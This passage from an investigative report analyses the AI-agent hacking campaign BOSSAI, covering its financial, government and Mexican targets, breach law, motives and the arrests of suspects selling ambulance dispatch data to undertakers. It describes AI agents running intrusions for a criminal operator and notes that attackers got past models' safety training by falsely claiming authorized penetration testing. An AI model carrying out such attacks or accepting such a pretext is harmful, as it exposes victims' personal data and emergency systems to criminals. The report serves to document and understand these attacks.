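Little is public about the other financial targets. Acronis mentions banks and lenders in its summary but doesn't give their number or say which of the eleven countries they were in. It also describes attacks on financial and other organizations as "some more successful than others", so the agents tried to break into at least some of the financial targets.

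Lagonsin names financial groups among the main targets in Taiwan. The only claim about financial targets in Mexico comes from Estadão's *IAs permitem que cibercriminosos ataquem vários países ao mesmo tempo*, a Brazilian article of 26 November 2026 about Acronis' first annual threat report. Estadão reports that the operator directed the system at financial organizations there, but gives no names or results. Lagonsin's account of Mexico is about household phone records.

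Both descriptions of Mexico could be accurate if the operator listed or attacked Mexican banks without breaching them. But the sentence in Estadão also covers Taiwan and Thailand, and it may be a loose summary. It is weak evidence that any Mexican bank was attacked and no evidence that one lost data.

If Reyes is right that the agents had only scanned or queued targets in at least eight of the remaining countries, any bank or lender that BOSSAI had attacked by then was in Taiwan, Thailand or Mexico. Taiwan is the most likely, since the known activity in Thailand was mostly at universities.

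| Financial targets | What the public accounts report | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Lending firm in Taiwan | SQL injection | Data taken |
| Mobile payment service, country not given | A flaw in the process for adding cards | No theft reported |
| Other financial groups in Taiwan | Targeted | None reported |
| Financial organizations in Mexico | Targeted, according to Estadão only | None reported |
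| Banks and lenders elsewhere | On the target lists, at most scanned if Reyes is right | None reported |

The impression that several financial firms were breached comes mostly from the word "targeted". For example, Cerrudo (2026), in *One Hacker Used 12 AI Agents to Target Taiwan's Emergency Services*, writes that BOSSAI "targeted universities, financial firms, and government systems". This is correct, but readers can't tell from it that there were three confirmed thefts from universities and only one from a financial firm.

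There may be a second financial victim among the three or so undescribed organizations where the agents got data or access, or among the 15 or so they attacked without a confirmed break-in. Acronis' sentence about confirmed breaches doesn't rule this out, because it mentions no financial companies at all, not even the lender.

### Cards with the wrong security code

Lagonsin also reports a flaw in a mobile payment service. Users adding a bank card to a payment app normally have to enter the CVV, the short security code printed on the card, but this service accepted cards even when the code was wrong. Lagonsin does not name the service or its country.

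The code is meant to show that the user has the actual card. Card industry rules forbid shops from keeping it after a payment goes through, so a criminal who steals a shop's customer database may get card numbers and expiry dates but no codes. If a payment app ignored the code, the criminal could add those cards to the app and try to spend from them.

The flaw may be less serious than it sounds. Many banks send the cardholder a one-time code before letting an app use the card, and a bank can also refuse the payment later. The app might have accepted the card on screen and then rejected it, and BOSSAI's agents were prone to mistaking failed tests for discoveries. Lagonsin's wording suggests that the researchers accepted the finding, but it doesn't make clear whether they checked it themselves.

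There is no report that the operator used the flaw to steal money or collect card details. The payment service counts as "attacked" on the scale used for the other victims, because the agents or the operator presumably had to submit a wrong code to find the flaw.

### Online shops and gambling sites

Acronis also lists e-commerce platforms and gambling sites among the targets. Neither Lagonsin nor Reyes describes a break-in at any of these, and their countries are not public.

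Online shops are attractive targets because they keep records of what people have bought. In a long-running Taiwanese fraud, a caller pretends to work for a shop and claims that a recent order was mistakenly set up as installments. The caller then talks the customer through "canceling" the payments at a cash machine, but the steps actually transfer money to the fraudster. The fraudster needs little more than the customer's name, phone number and order details.

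Gambling sites hold customers' balances and personal details. Taiwan bans most online gambling and can fine the players. If any of these sites served Taiwanese customers illegally, the site and its customers would have little reason to report a theft, so a break-in would be less likely to become public than one at a bank. The customers would also be easier to blackmail.

### What Taiwanese law requires after a breach

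Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act applies to the lender whether or not it is a bank. Article 27 requires companies to properly secure the personal data they hold. Sixteen injection points would be hard to defend under this article, since preventing them has been standard practice for about two decades.

In its long-standing form, Article 12 requires a company to notify the people affected by a data theft once it has established the facts, if the theft resulted from a violation of the Act. The company has to describe what happened and what it has done about it. It can do so by letter, phone, text message or email, or through a public notice if contacting everyone would cost too much. The article contains no deadline and nothing about reporting to a regulator. Rules for particular industries add some of these requirements, often with a 72-hour limit. Online shops, for example, have to report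 serious breaches to the Ministry of Digital Affairs within that time.

The legislature passed a stricter version in October 2025. Under the amended Article 12, a company's duty to notify people begins when it learns of the theft, whether or not it broke the law. The company must also act at once to limit the damage, keep records of the incident and report it to the authorities if it exceeds a set threshold. The amendments transfer supervision in stages from the ministries to a new independent regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission. The cabinet decides when the amendments take effect, so the lender's exact duties depend on whether they were in force when it learned of the theft.

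Under either version, the lender would probably have to tell its customers if the table contained their personal data. If it instead contained staff logins that named the employees, the lender would only have to tell its staff.

The fine for poor security is between NT$20,000 and NT$2 million, or up to NT$15 million (about US$500,000) in serious cases. Compensation could cost the firm more. When people can't easily prove their losses, a court may award each of them between NT$500 and NT$20,000, usually up to a total of NT$200 million for one incident. For a theft affecting 10,000 customers, the total would be between NT$5 million and NT$200 million. For one affecting 50 employees, it would be at most NT$1 million.

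### Statements by the firm and the authorities

The coverage of BOSSAI quotes neither the lender nor a financial regulator. As with the Thai universities, this is weak evidence that the lender did not report the theft, and the lender may not know about it.

Taiwanese investigators have spoken only about the emergency services. The police referred the suspects to prosecutors partly for violating the Personal Data Protection Act, according to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026). The personal data in that accusation is the times, places and types of emergency calls.

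Investigators could still identify the lender if one of the seized computers or phones holds a copy of the account table. The copy would also show them what the table contained and link the device's owner to the theft.

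## Government systems in Taiwan and phone records from Mexico

Besides the Taipei systems and the dispatch vendor, BOSSAI's agents targeted four other organizations or systems tied to Taiwan's emergency services. The Hacker News reports no confirmed break-in at any of the four. The last column of this table uses the same scale as for the other victims.

| Target | What the agents did | Reported result | Stage |
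|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency management information system | Found an encryption key in the website's public code, which exposed the contents of session cookies | No confirmed compromise | Attacked, possibly entered |
| National disaster-response center | Ran a scanning tool, which reported a critical flaw | The flaw did not exist | Scanned |
| National fire agency's login portal | Guessed logins | No confirmed access | Attacked |
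| Fire departments in five cities | Identified the software their systems run | No confirmed compromise | Scanned |

### The key in the public code

The emergency management system had the most serious known weakness of the four. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a session cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends back with each request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The emergency management site encrypted its cookies with AES-256, which nobody is known to have broken. But the key was in the code it sent to every visitor's browser, so anyone who looked could find it.

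According to The Hacker News, the exposed cookie contents included an administrator's identity. This is odd, because a browser normally holds only its own user's cookies. The website may have carelessly put an administrator's details in ordinary visitors' cookies, or the agents may have obtained an administrator's cookie, which would mean they had already got past some other protection. In either case, the administrator's identity was probably not public, so on a strict reading the agents "entered" this system.

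Reading a cookie is much less harmful than forging one. AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so an attacker who has the key may also be able to forge a cookie that names the administrator as its owner. This wouldn't work on the many websites that keep their own record of who is logged in and reject any cookie that doesn't match it. There is no report that the agents tried a forged cookie or that one would have worked.

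### The flaw that did not exist

The false alarm at the disaster-response center concerned remote code execution, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on a server. If real, it would have been the most serious finding on the list.

The cause of the error is not public, but scanning tools often make this mistake because they read the version number a web server sends and look up that version's known flaws. Operating system suppliers commonly fix flaws without changing the version number, so the tool reports a flaw that the supplier fixed long ago. An attacker who trusts the report wastes time on it. For the center, the episode was only a scan, which any public website receives many times a day.

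### The national fire agency

The fire agency's portal uses single sign-on, so one correctly guessed login could have given the agents access to several systems.

The prosecutors' accusation that the suspects broke into the agency's systems is based partly on evidence the researchers did not have. According to 報新聞, investigators compared records of unusual connections to the systems with traces of network use and other digital evidence, and concluded that the intruders had obtained the times, places and types of emergency calls. If the court accepts this, the fire agency belongs under "data taken", even though the operator's server contained evidence only of failed guesses at a login page.

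Neither 報新聞 nor 張 identifies the agency system that the suspects allegedly entered. 張 describes it as part of the dispatch network, so it was probably not the portal itself, though a single sign-on account might have given access to it. 三立新聞網 reports that the hackers called themselves "bossjy", a name that further links the criminal case to Acronis' findings.

### Fire departments in five cities

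An attacker who knows what software a fire department runs can look up the software's known flaws or find other departments that use it.

The published accounts don't name the five cities. They may be Taiwan's six special municipalities, its largest cities, minus Taipei, but this is only a guess. If so, they include Taoyuan, and the researchers describe its fire department as "scanned" while the prosecutors describe it as "entered". Both could easily be true, since an intruder usually scans a system before breaking into it.

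Taoyuan's fire department has given the most detailed public response of any organization in the case. 張 reports that the department will keep monitoring for unusual logins and log entries, block malicious internet addresses and use endpoint detection software, which looks for suspicious behavior on individual computers. Monitoring logins is a routine precaution, though it would be especially useful if the intruders had used a working password.

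Lagonsin adds "government portals" to the list of Taiwanese targets without further detail. Acronis also lists military systems, but the only one with a published location is in Honduras, and an agent dropped it as out of scope. None of the accounts includes a break-in at a military system.

### The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026

The attack that the Israeli company Dream reported in August is separate from the BOSSAI campaign. That attack's best-known figures are 85 compromised government accounts and more than 2,500 stolen personnel records.

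Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the attack to 1–4 July 2026. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that the attackers mapped 21 connected government systems in those four days. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the digital ministry noticed the attacks itself that month and that the National Institute for Cyber Security sent the first alerts on 20 July. If Tenable's dates are right, the alerts started 16 days after the attack ended.

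| | BOSSAI | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | One person in Hualien, according to Acronis; three suspects, according to Taiwanese investigators | Unknown; Dream's researchers suspect a connection to China |
| Known timing | Attacks on fire and ambulance systems from April 2026 | 1–4 July 2026 |
| Work by humans | The operator carried reports from agent to agent | "Near-autonomous", according to Dream |
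| Files recovered from the attackers | More than 90,000 | Nearly 1,400 |
| Government data taken | Emergency dispatch records | Personnel records, among other data |
| Official confirmation | Investigation Bureau, for emergency services only | Ministry of Digital Affairs |

The July system was more automated than BOSSAI, but it is unclear by how much. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes "Learning Cycles", sessions in which the system searched vulnerability databases and security research for techniques suited to its target. Dream acknowledged that people had carefully adjusted the system. Many of the security professionals whose reactions SC Media collected would not call the attack fully autonomous, and the digital ministry described a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents.

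Here, as in the coverage of BOSSAI, "targeted" could mean either scanned or breached. Focus Taiwan, citing the Financial Times, writes that the attackers later "expanded their operations" to at least seven energy companies and the nuclear safety agency. Dream, quoted by CyberScoop, says the system scanned these organizations for weaknesses. The choice of targets is worrying, but scanning isn't evidence that anyone got into their systems.

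CyberScoop reports that the July attackers got around the models' safety training by presenting their work as authorized penetration testing. But some of the models that BOSSAI's operator tried asked for proof of permission, which the operator did not provide. Acronis says it is unclear how the models would have responded to a forged letter from a client. The July attack suggests that a false claim of permission is enough for at least some models.

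The two operations can reasonably be treated as unrelated unless new evidence appears. Dream and Acronis found different collections of files and describe different victims, and no published account connects the operations. Two other apparent differences are weaker evidence. The ministry saw clear signs that the July attack came from overseas, but 張 reports that the BOSSAI suspects worked through rented servers abroad, so their attacks could have looked foreign too. Focus Taiwan also mentions internal communications in simplified Chinese, which people write in mainland China but not normally in Taiwan. If agents wrote some of those messages, the script might only reflect the models the attackers used.

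### Phone records from Mexico

In Mexico the operator mostly compiled lists of people. Lagonsin reports a directory of about 206,800 home phone records, with names, addresses and postal codes, covering several cities and affluent neighborhoods. The operator also used a program to copy roughly 124,000 records from a directory website. The two collections total about 331,000 records, though some households may appear in both.

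Lagonsin attributes the first figure to Acronis' researchers, and Reyes gives the same one. No Mexican organization has confirmed it. The figure counts entries rather than people. Some entries may be duplicates or disconnected numbers, and the models may have invented others. There is no report that anyone checked a sample of the records against real households.

If every entry is a different household, the directory covers about one in 170 of the roughly 35 million homes counted in Mexico's 2020 census. The share would be much higher in the affluent neighborhoods the operator focused on.

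A list like this is useful for fraud and extortion. In a crime common in Mexico, a caller claims to have kidnapped a relative and demands immediate payment. Knowing the family's name and street address makes the caller more convincing, and a list of wealthy neighborhoods helps the caller avoid people who can't pay much. People who still have a listed home phone are likely to be older than average. But there is no evidence that the operator sold the records or that anyone has used them.

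### Where the names came from

Reyes reports that the operator built the records from government statistics, postal code lists and data from the telecommunications authority. These sources can't explain the whole directory, because what Mexico normally publishes under those headings doesn't identify households:

- The statistics institute, INEGI, publishes census results as totals for small areas. They show where people are better off but not who lives there.
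- The postal service's list matches neighborhoods to postal codes.
- The telecommunications regulator's numbering plan shows which blocks of phone numbers belong to which town and phone company. It doesn't list the subscribers.

The names and street addresses must therefore have come from somewhere else, unless an agency released something it shouldn't have. The most likely source is phone directories, which Acronis lists among the campaign's targets. The operator is known to have scraped one. The operator could have used the official data to find out which neighborhoods were wealthy and which numbers to expect there, and taken the names and addresses from a directory. This is a reconstruction, but it would fit both Reyes' list of sources and Lagonsin's mention of affluent neighborhoods.

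An older leak is another possibility. In 2016 a security researcher found the records of more than 93 million Mexican voters on an unprotected server. A copy of that database would provide names and addresses, although voter rolls don't normally include phone numbers.

At least one criminal also had access to more recent stolen data. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes one operator who used AI to help compromise nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The breach affected tax records, civil registry data, vehicle records and patient files. Investigators recovered 1,088 of the attacker's prompts, which had led to 5,317 commands by the AI.

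No published account links that case to the Mexican part of BOSSAI. The two are easy to confuse because both involved a lone operator, AI and Mexican personal data, and researchers learned the details of both from the attacker's servers. The earlier attacker broke into government agencies, while BOSSAI's operator is only reported to have collected and combined Mexican data.

### Whether the Mexican agencies are victims

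No account describes a break-in in Mexico. Lagonsin writes of "bulk collection" and "scraping", and Reyes describes records "built" from official data. Mexico is therefore one of the campaign's three affected countries only if the campaign is taken to include collecting published data.

If the operator used only published files, the three agencies were sources of information and shouldn't be counted as victims. They need not even have been on the target list. Someone who downloads a postal code list is using it as the postal service intended, and the service loses nothing. Counting the agencies would also inflate the total of about ten organizations by up to three.

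Harmless information can become dangerous when someone combines it, as in a list of wealthy families with their addresses and phone numbers. But the people on the list bear that harm, not the agencies. Publishing less might be sensible if the official files had contained names, but average incomes and postal codes have too many legitimate uses to withhold for this reason.

The directory website can more plausibly be called a victim, because operators of such sites usually forbid bulk copying in their terms of use, and some try to block it. But the agents presumably copied only pages that anyone could open. On the scale used here, the website's data was exposed and then taken, but no one entered the system.

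Regulators sometimes hold a company responsible when its users' data is scraped. In 2022 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €265 million for not designing its search and contact features to prevent the scraping of Facebook users' details, including phone numbers.

### Mexican and Taiwanese law

Mexico replaced its data protection laws for private parties and for government bodies in March 2025. The law for government bodies treats unauthorized copying, access or use as a security breach. If a breach significantly harms people's rights, the agency must inform them and the authorities. Copying files that an agency offers for download isn't unauthorized, so the three agencies would have nothing to report. This may be why no Mexican authority has publicly commented on the records, although they may also be unaware of them.

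The law generally requires private parties to have consent to use someone's personal data, but makes an exception for data from publicly accessible sources. A 2011 regulation under the previous law counted telephone directories among these sources, but still required respect for people's reasonable expectation of privacy. The 2025 law defines the sources more narrowly, as databases that a law opens to the public, so a commercial directory website may not qualify. Even if it does, the exception only removes the need for consent and doesn't make it lawful to collect data for fraud.

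Mexico would struggle to enforce any of this against someone in Taiwan. Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act could matter more, because it doesn't protect only Taiwanese citizens. It permits collecting personal data from generally available sources for a specific purpose, unless the person concerned has a clearly stronger interest in preventing it. Someone who collects data illegally for unlawful profit can face up to five years in prison if the collection is likely to harm others. Prosecutors would have to show what the operator meant to do with the Mexican records. The public accusations against the three suspects concern only Taiwan's emergency services.

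## How the targets were chosen

The operator first picked a country and a kind of organization for BOSSAI's agents to attack, such as Thai universities, and collected the addresses of their systems. The operator or an agent then picked which of those systems seemed worth attacking. The first choice reveals more about the motive, because the second depended mostly on which systems looked weak.

### Making the lists

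The operator's method for choosing targets is public only for Thailand. Lagonsin reports that the operator found hundreds of potential university targets there with infrastructure search tools, then gave priority to those that looked most vulnerable. Which tools the operator used isn't public, but the best-known ones, Shodan and Censys, constantly probe the public internet and index the replies. A user can search for every web server in one country that runs a certain outdated program and get the addresses within seconds.

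Thai universities are especially easy to collect in this way because most of their web addresses end in "ac.th", which is reserved for academic institutions. SpringNews describes the campaign as clearly aimed at Thai education, but the operator could have made most of the list of 489 targets with a few searches, so its length is weak evidence of how much Thai universities mattered to them.

There is no similar account for Taiwan, although The Hacker News and Lagonsin agree that it was the most heavily targeted country. Neither explains whether that means the most organizations, the most attempts or the most time. The agents went well beyond compiling a list when they targeted the emergency services there. They requested records through an API, tried default passwords, guessed logins and searched a website's code for keys.

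Lagonsin attributes the ranking of the Thai targets to the operator, but an agent may have done much of it. The operator could still add or drop targets whenever one agent passed a report to another, though the volume of reports limited this control.

### The Honduran military base

Acronis says the agents passed over potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, because they considered them out of scope. It blames the operator's instruction not to ask questions. Lagonsin adds that an agent found the Honduran system during a search related to Mexico.

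A human assistant would probably have asked whether the base was of interest. The agent had to guess, and it interpreted its task narrowly. A broader interpretation would have exposed the base to attack, so the instruction left an important choice to a model with little information about what the operator wanted. Acronis also warns of the opposite error, "scope drift", in which an agent gradually takes on work outside its task.

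The agent's caution may have come from the penetration-testing software. Professional testers agree with a client on which systems they may attack, and accessing any others can be a crime, so the software often includes instructions for agents to attack only the agreed systems. BOSSAI's agents may have been following a rule meant to protect bystanders, though their exact instructions are not public.

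The find may also have been less valuable than it sounds. Acronis refers to a military base, but Lagonsin calls it a military "host", meaning a single computer on a network, which could simply run an ordinary public website. No account records whether the operator ever learned of the find.

The episode also shows that a search about one country could turn up systems in another. Some of the eleven countries could therefore be on the operator's lists even though the operator didn't choose them. It is unclear whether Honduras is one of the eleven.

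### Opportunism

Acronis reports no clear goal beyond compromising as many organizations as possible, presumably for money. If so, the operator had no particular victims in mind and expected to profit somehow from whatever the agents could reach.

Among the listed systems, the operator favored targets that looked vulnerable, and the successful attacks used simple weaknesses. The mix of universities, lenders, online shops and gambling sites also suggests that the operator was not particular about the type of target.

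The focus on Taiwan is harder to explain. Taiwan has about 0.3% of the world's population, so an operator looking for weak systems anywhere would find nearly all of them outside Taiwan. Criminals also have reason to avoid victims in their own country, where the police can search their homes. Many Russian-speaking ransomware groups spare Russian organizations for this reason. The operator may have preferred Taiwan because of the language, but that wouldn't explain the operator's strong interest in fire departments.

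The targeting of Thai universities is easier to explain as opportunism, because an opportunist can work through one convenient group at a time, and universities tend to have many old websites.

The Mexican phone records are the hardest to explain if the operator only wanted to compromise as many organizations as possible, because compiling a directory doesn't compromise any. The operator also concentrated on affluent neighborhoods, which suggests a plan for using the records.

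### Personal data for sale

The operator may instead have chosen organizations for the personal data they held, intending to sell it. Most of what the agents collected would suit this purpose: student information, emergency call records, data on Mexican households and perhaps the lender's account table. This motive would also explain why phone directories, online shops and gambling sites were among the targets. Lagonsin reports that Acronis found no clear political or ideological motive and considered financial gain the most likely motive.

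However, there is no report that anyone sold or offered to sell the Thai, Mexican or lender data. This doesn't count heavily against the explanation, because the researchers could have missed sales even though they had the operator's command history and conversations with the agents. Taiwanese investigators say that the suspects sold ambulance data to funeral businesses, yet Acronis still described the attacker's goal as unclear in November. If the investigators are right, the sellers probably dealt with buyers by phone or in messages that were not on the server, and they could have sold the other data in the same way.

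The operator could also have made money without selling data. A fraudster can use student or household records directly, and criminals sell working administrator passwords. The flaw in the mobile payment service might have allowed purchases with stolen cards. "Financial gain" is therefore a safer description of the motive than "data for sale", although neither explains the interest in military systems very well.

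### Espionage

In its summary, Acronis suggests money as the motive and says it is unclear whether the attacker has any specific affiliation. The idea that BOSSAI was a spying operation comes mainly from one phrase in Acronis' introduction, which gives the attacker's goal as "persistent espionage campaigns". The Hacker News also files its article under "Cyber Espionage".

The two passages may not conflict, because security companies sometimes use "espionage" loosely for any quiet, long-running theft of information. The phrase also appears in a lighthearted comparison with people who use AI agents to organize their calendars, so it was probably not a careful judgment about who was behind the campaign.

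Some of the targets would interest a foreign intelligence service. Emergency dispatch records could show how quickly a city responds to a disaster, and military systems are an obvious target for spies. China has strong reasons to collect such information about Taiwan. But a spy would have little use for gambling sites or the home phone numbers of wealthy Mexicans, unless the hackers targeted them to disguise the espionage.

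The agent's decision to drop the Honduran base is modest evidence against espionage, because the agent would probably have kept the base if the operator had asked for military targets in the region. But the operator may have wanted such targets without telling the agent.

The criminal case gives a better reason to doubt that the campaign was espionage. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau handles counterespionage as well as cybercrime, but the suspected offenses that 報新聞 lists concern telecommunications, computer misuse and personal data, not national security. Prosecutors could add national security accusations later, but so far there is very little public evidence of espionage.

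### The alleged sales to funeral businesses

On 2 September 2026, police in Zhongli District, Taoyuan, caught an undertaker surnamed Su. According to 報新聞, Su had no legally registered funeral company. He allegedly told bereaved families that a government agency had assigned him to help them, charged high fees and then failed to provide the services. Investigators spent more than two months tracing how he learned of accidents and deaths.

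They concluded that he had worked with three men with IT backgrounds, surnamed Chang, Lin and Li. 詹 reports that the alleged scheme began in April. According to the Investigation Bureau, as reported by 張, the three men set up BOSSAI through rented servers abroad and used its agents to attack national and local fire and ambulance dispatch systems.

They were allegedly looking for out-of-hospital cardiac arrests, in which a person's heart stops before they reach a hospital. Most of these patients die. An undertaker who sees the call can reach the family before any competitor.

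It is unclear how many funeral businesses received the data. The accounts by 張 and 詹 describe sales to the funeral trade in general, while 報新聞, which follows the police, mentions only Su. None gives a price or the number of calls.

The Taipei dispatch records would suit this business well. An attacker who requests new ones every minute or so may get nearly the same benefit as a live feed would give. However, the published accusations name the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department, not Taipei's.

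### Searches and detentions in November

The Investigation Bureau dates the searches to 12 and 13 November, while the police give 10 and 12 November, possibly because they are describing different parts of one operation. The Bureau's dates are for searches by eight teams at the homes of the three hacking suspects and others connected to the case, in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. The police also count the arrest of Yang, a dealer in used radios, which may have taken place on 10 November. They may have left out the searches on 13 November because those produced no further arrests. These explanations are guesses, since none of the accounts matches each person to a date.

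三立新聞網 and 報新聞 report that a court ordered two hacking suspects detained, while 詹 reports three detentions, including Su's.

| Person | Alleged role | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Su | Undertaker who worked with the hackers | Detained, according to 詹 |
| Chang | Hacking suspect | Detained |
| Lin | Hacking suspect | Detained |
| Li | Hacking suspect | Released on bail of NT$137,000 (about US$4,300) |
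| Yang | Sold radios programmed with fire service channels | Court refused to order detention |

These decisions don't establish guilt. To detain a suspect before trial, a Taiwanese court must find strong grounds for suspicion and, usually, a risk that the suspect will flee, destroy evidence or influence witnesses. The law allows two months of detention before an indictment, with one extension of up to two months, so prosecutors would have to indict Chang and Lin by about mid-March 2027 or release them. According to reports from 16 November, the investigation was still widening, and no indictment has been publicly reported since.

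### One operator or three suspects

Acronis attributes BOSSAI to one person in Hualien City, while the Investigation Bureau names Chang, Lin and Li. One of the three may well be the person Acronis describes, because the Bureau's teams also searched homes in Hualien.

The others could have found customers, delivered data or paid for servers without using the agents. Both accounts would then be broadly right. The Bureau didn't divide the work this way in its statement, but it may have been describing the group's work as a whole, as short official statements often do.

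One person seems to have carried every report between BOSSAI's agents and fallen behind. This gives some support to Acronis's view, since a team of three could have shared the reading. But three people could also have shared one account. Login addresses, working hours, and the phones and computers that investigators seized would help to show whether one person or three used it.

The suspects may also not be the people behind the server that Acronis examined. The shared name "BOSSAI" is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, because Acronis published it 12 days before the case became public and investigators could have borrowed it. The suspects' reported group name, "bossjy", is better evidence if it came from their own messages or devices. The investigation also began with an undertaker in September, two months before Acronis published anything, and led to the same kind of target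 and the same part of Taiwan. The two accounts very probably concern the same operation, but this doesn't show that all three suspects took part in its attacks abroad.

### The Kaohsiung case

Funeral businesses in Taiwan had allegedly paid for hacked dispatch data before. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that funeral companies commissioned a former ambulance driver surnamed Pan in 2021 to study the fire service's dispatch system. Pan began hacking it the next year. When investigators searched Pan's home in March 2025, the operation had expanded to live incident data from 21 of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties.

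An attack connected with one city could spread so far because the software was shared. Kaohsiung's fire department had built and maintained the National Fire Agency's mobile dispatch app, according to 監察院 (the Control Yuan), a government body that investigates official misconduct. BOSSAI's alleged attack on the agency could also have exposed calls from many places, but the extent of that access is unreported.

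Pan put the data on a private online platform that four funeral companies watched around the clock. Their employees located the emergencies with Google Maps and a website showing live street cameras. Some arrived before the ambulance and handed out business cards. Investigators estimated that each company gained five to ten funerals a month.

Pan earned between several thousand and tens of thousands of New Taiwan dollars a month (roughly US$100 to a few thousand), according to the Taipei Times. A single funeral in Taiwan can easily cost more than that, so the data was probably worth far more to the companies than they paid.

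The system received more than 30 million unauthorized connections a year, or about one every second. Abnormal traffic disrupted it in the summer of 2024, and a tip that August led to the investigation. Prosecutors said Pan confessed. Focus Taiwan's *Hacker detained for selling emergency response data to funeral firms* (2025) reports that people connected to the funeral businesses were released on bail of NT$30,000 to NT$500,000.

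The Pan case makes the accusation against the BOSSAI suspects more plausible, because it shows that such data had buyers. It also shows that the data could be stolen without AI agents, since the reports about Pan mention none. But it is not evidence that these suspects are guilty, and there is no public evidence that they knew Pan.

Hacking was only one way to get the information. The Control Yuan reports that a squad leader and ten other firefighters in New Taipei leaked emergency calls or system passwords to three funeral companies between September 2021 and July 2024. Prosecutors indicted the squad leader and others in a case that included bribery.

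Two cases suggest that early news of a death was still valuable after Pan's arrest. 黃 (2026) reports in *獨家》高雄3救護車遭偷掛追蹤器 警方火速破案逮殯葬兼差男* that police in Kaohsiung arrested a pawnshop employee in April 2026 on suspicion of hiding AirTags, small tracking devices, under three ambulances. The police believed he also worked part-time in the funeral trade. BOSSAI's alleged attacks on the fire service began the same month, probably by coincidence.

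### Targets that the funeral trade explains

The alleged sales explain why an operator in Taiwan would attack emergency services despite the risk of arrest at home, but not why most of the other targets were chosen.

| Target | How well the funeral trade explains it |
|---|---|
| Taipei dispatch system | Very well, because the records show where and when emergencies happen |
| National Fire Agency and city fire departments | Well, as sources of more calls |
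| Fire-dispatch vendor | Fairly well, if its database could lead to its customers' calls |
| Emergency management system and disaster-response center | Partly, since the operator may have expected to find dispatch data there |
| Taipei platform with patient data from 2018 | Poorly, because the data was too old to help an undertaker |
| Taiwanese lender and other financial targets | Not at all |
| Thai universities | Not at all |
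| Mexican phone records | Not at all |

The agents may have found the 2018 patient data while looking for current calls. That does not explain the lender, the universities or the Mexican households, which were most likely targeted to make money in some other way.

The operator may have built BOSSAI for the funeral trade and then tried it on other targets that might be profitable, or may have started with broad, opportunistic attacks and found that ambulance data had reliable buyers. Other customers could also have ordered particular data. The Mexican directory looks most like such an order, because it covers a narrow group of people far from Taiwan, but no customer for it is known.
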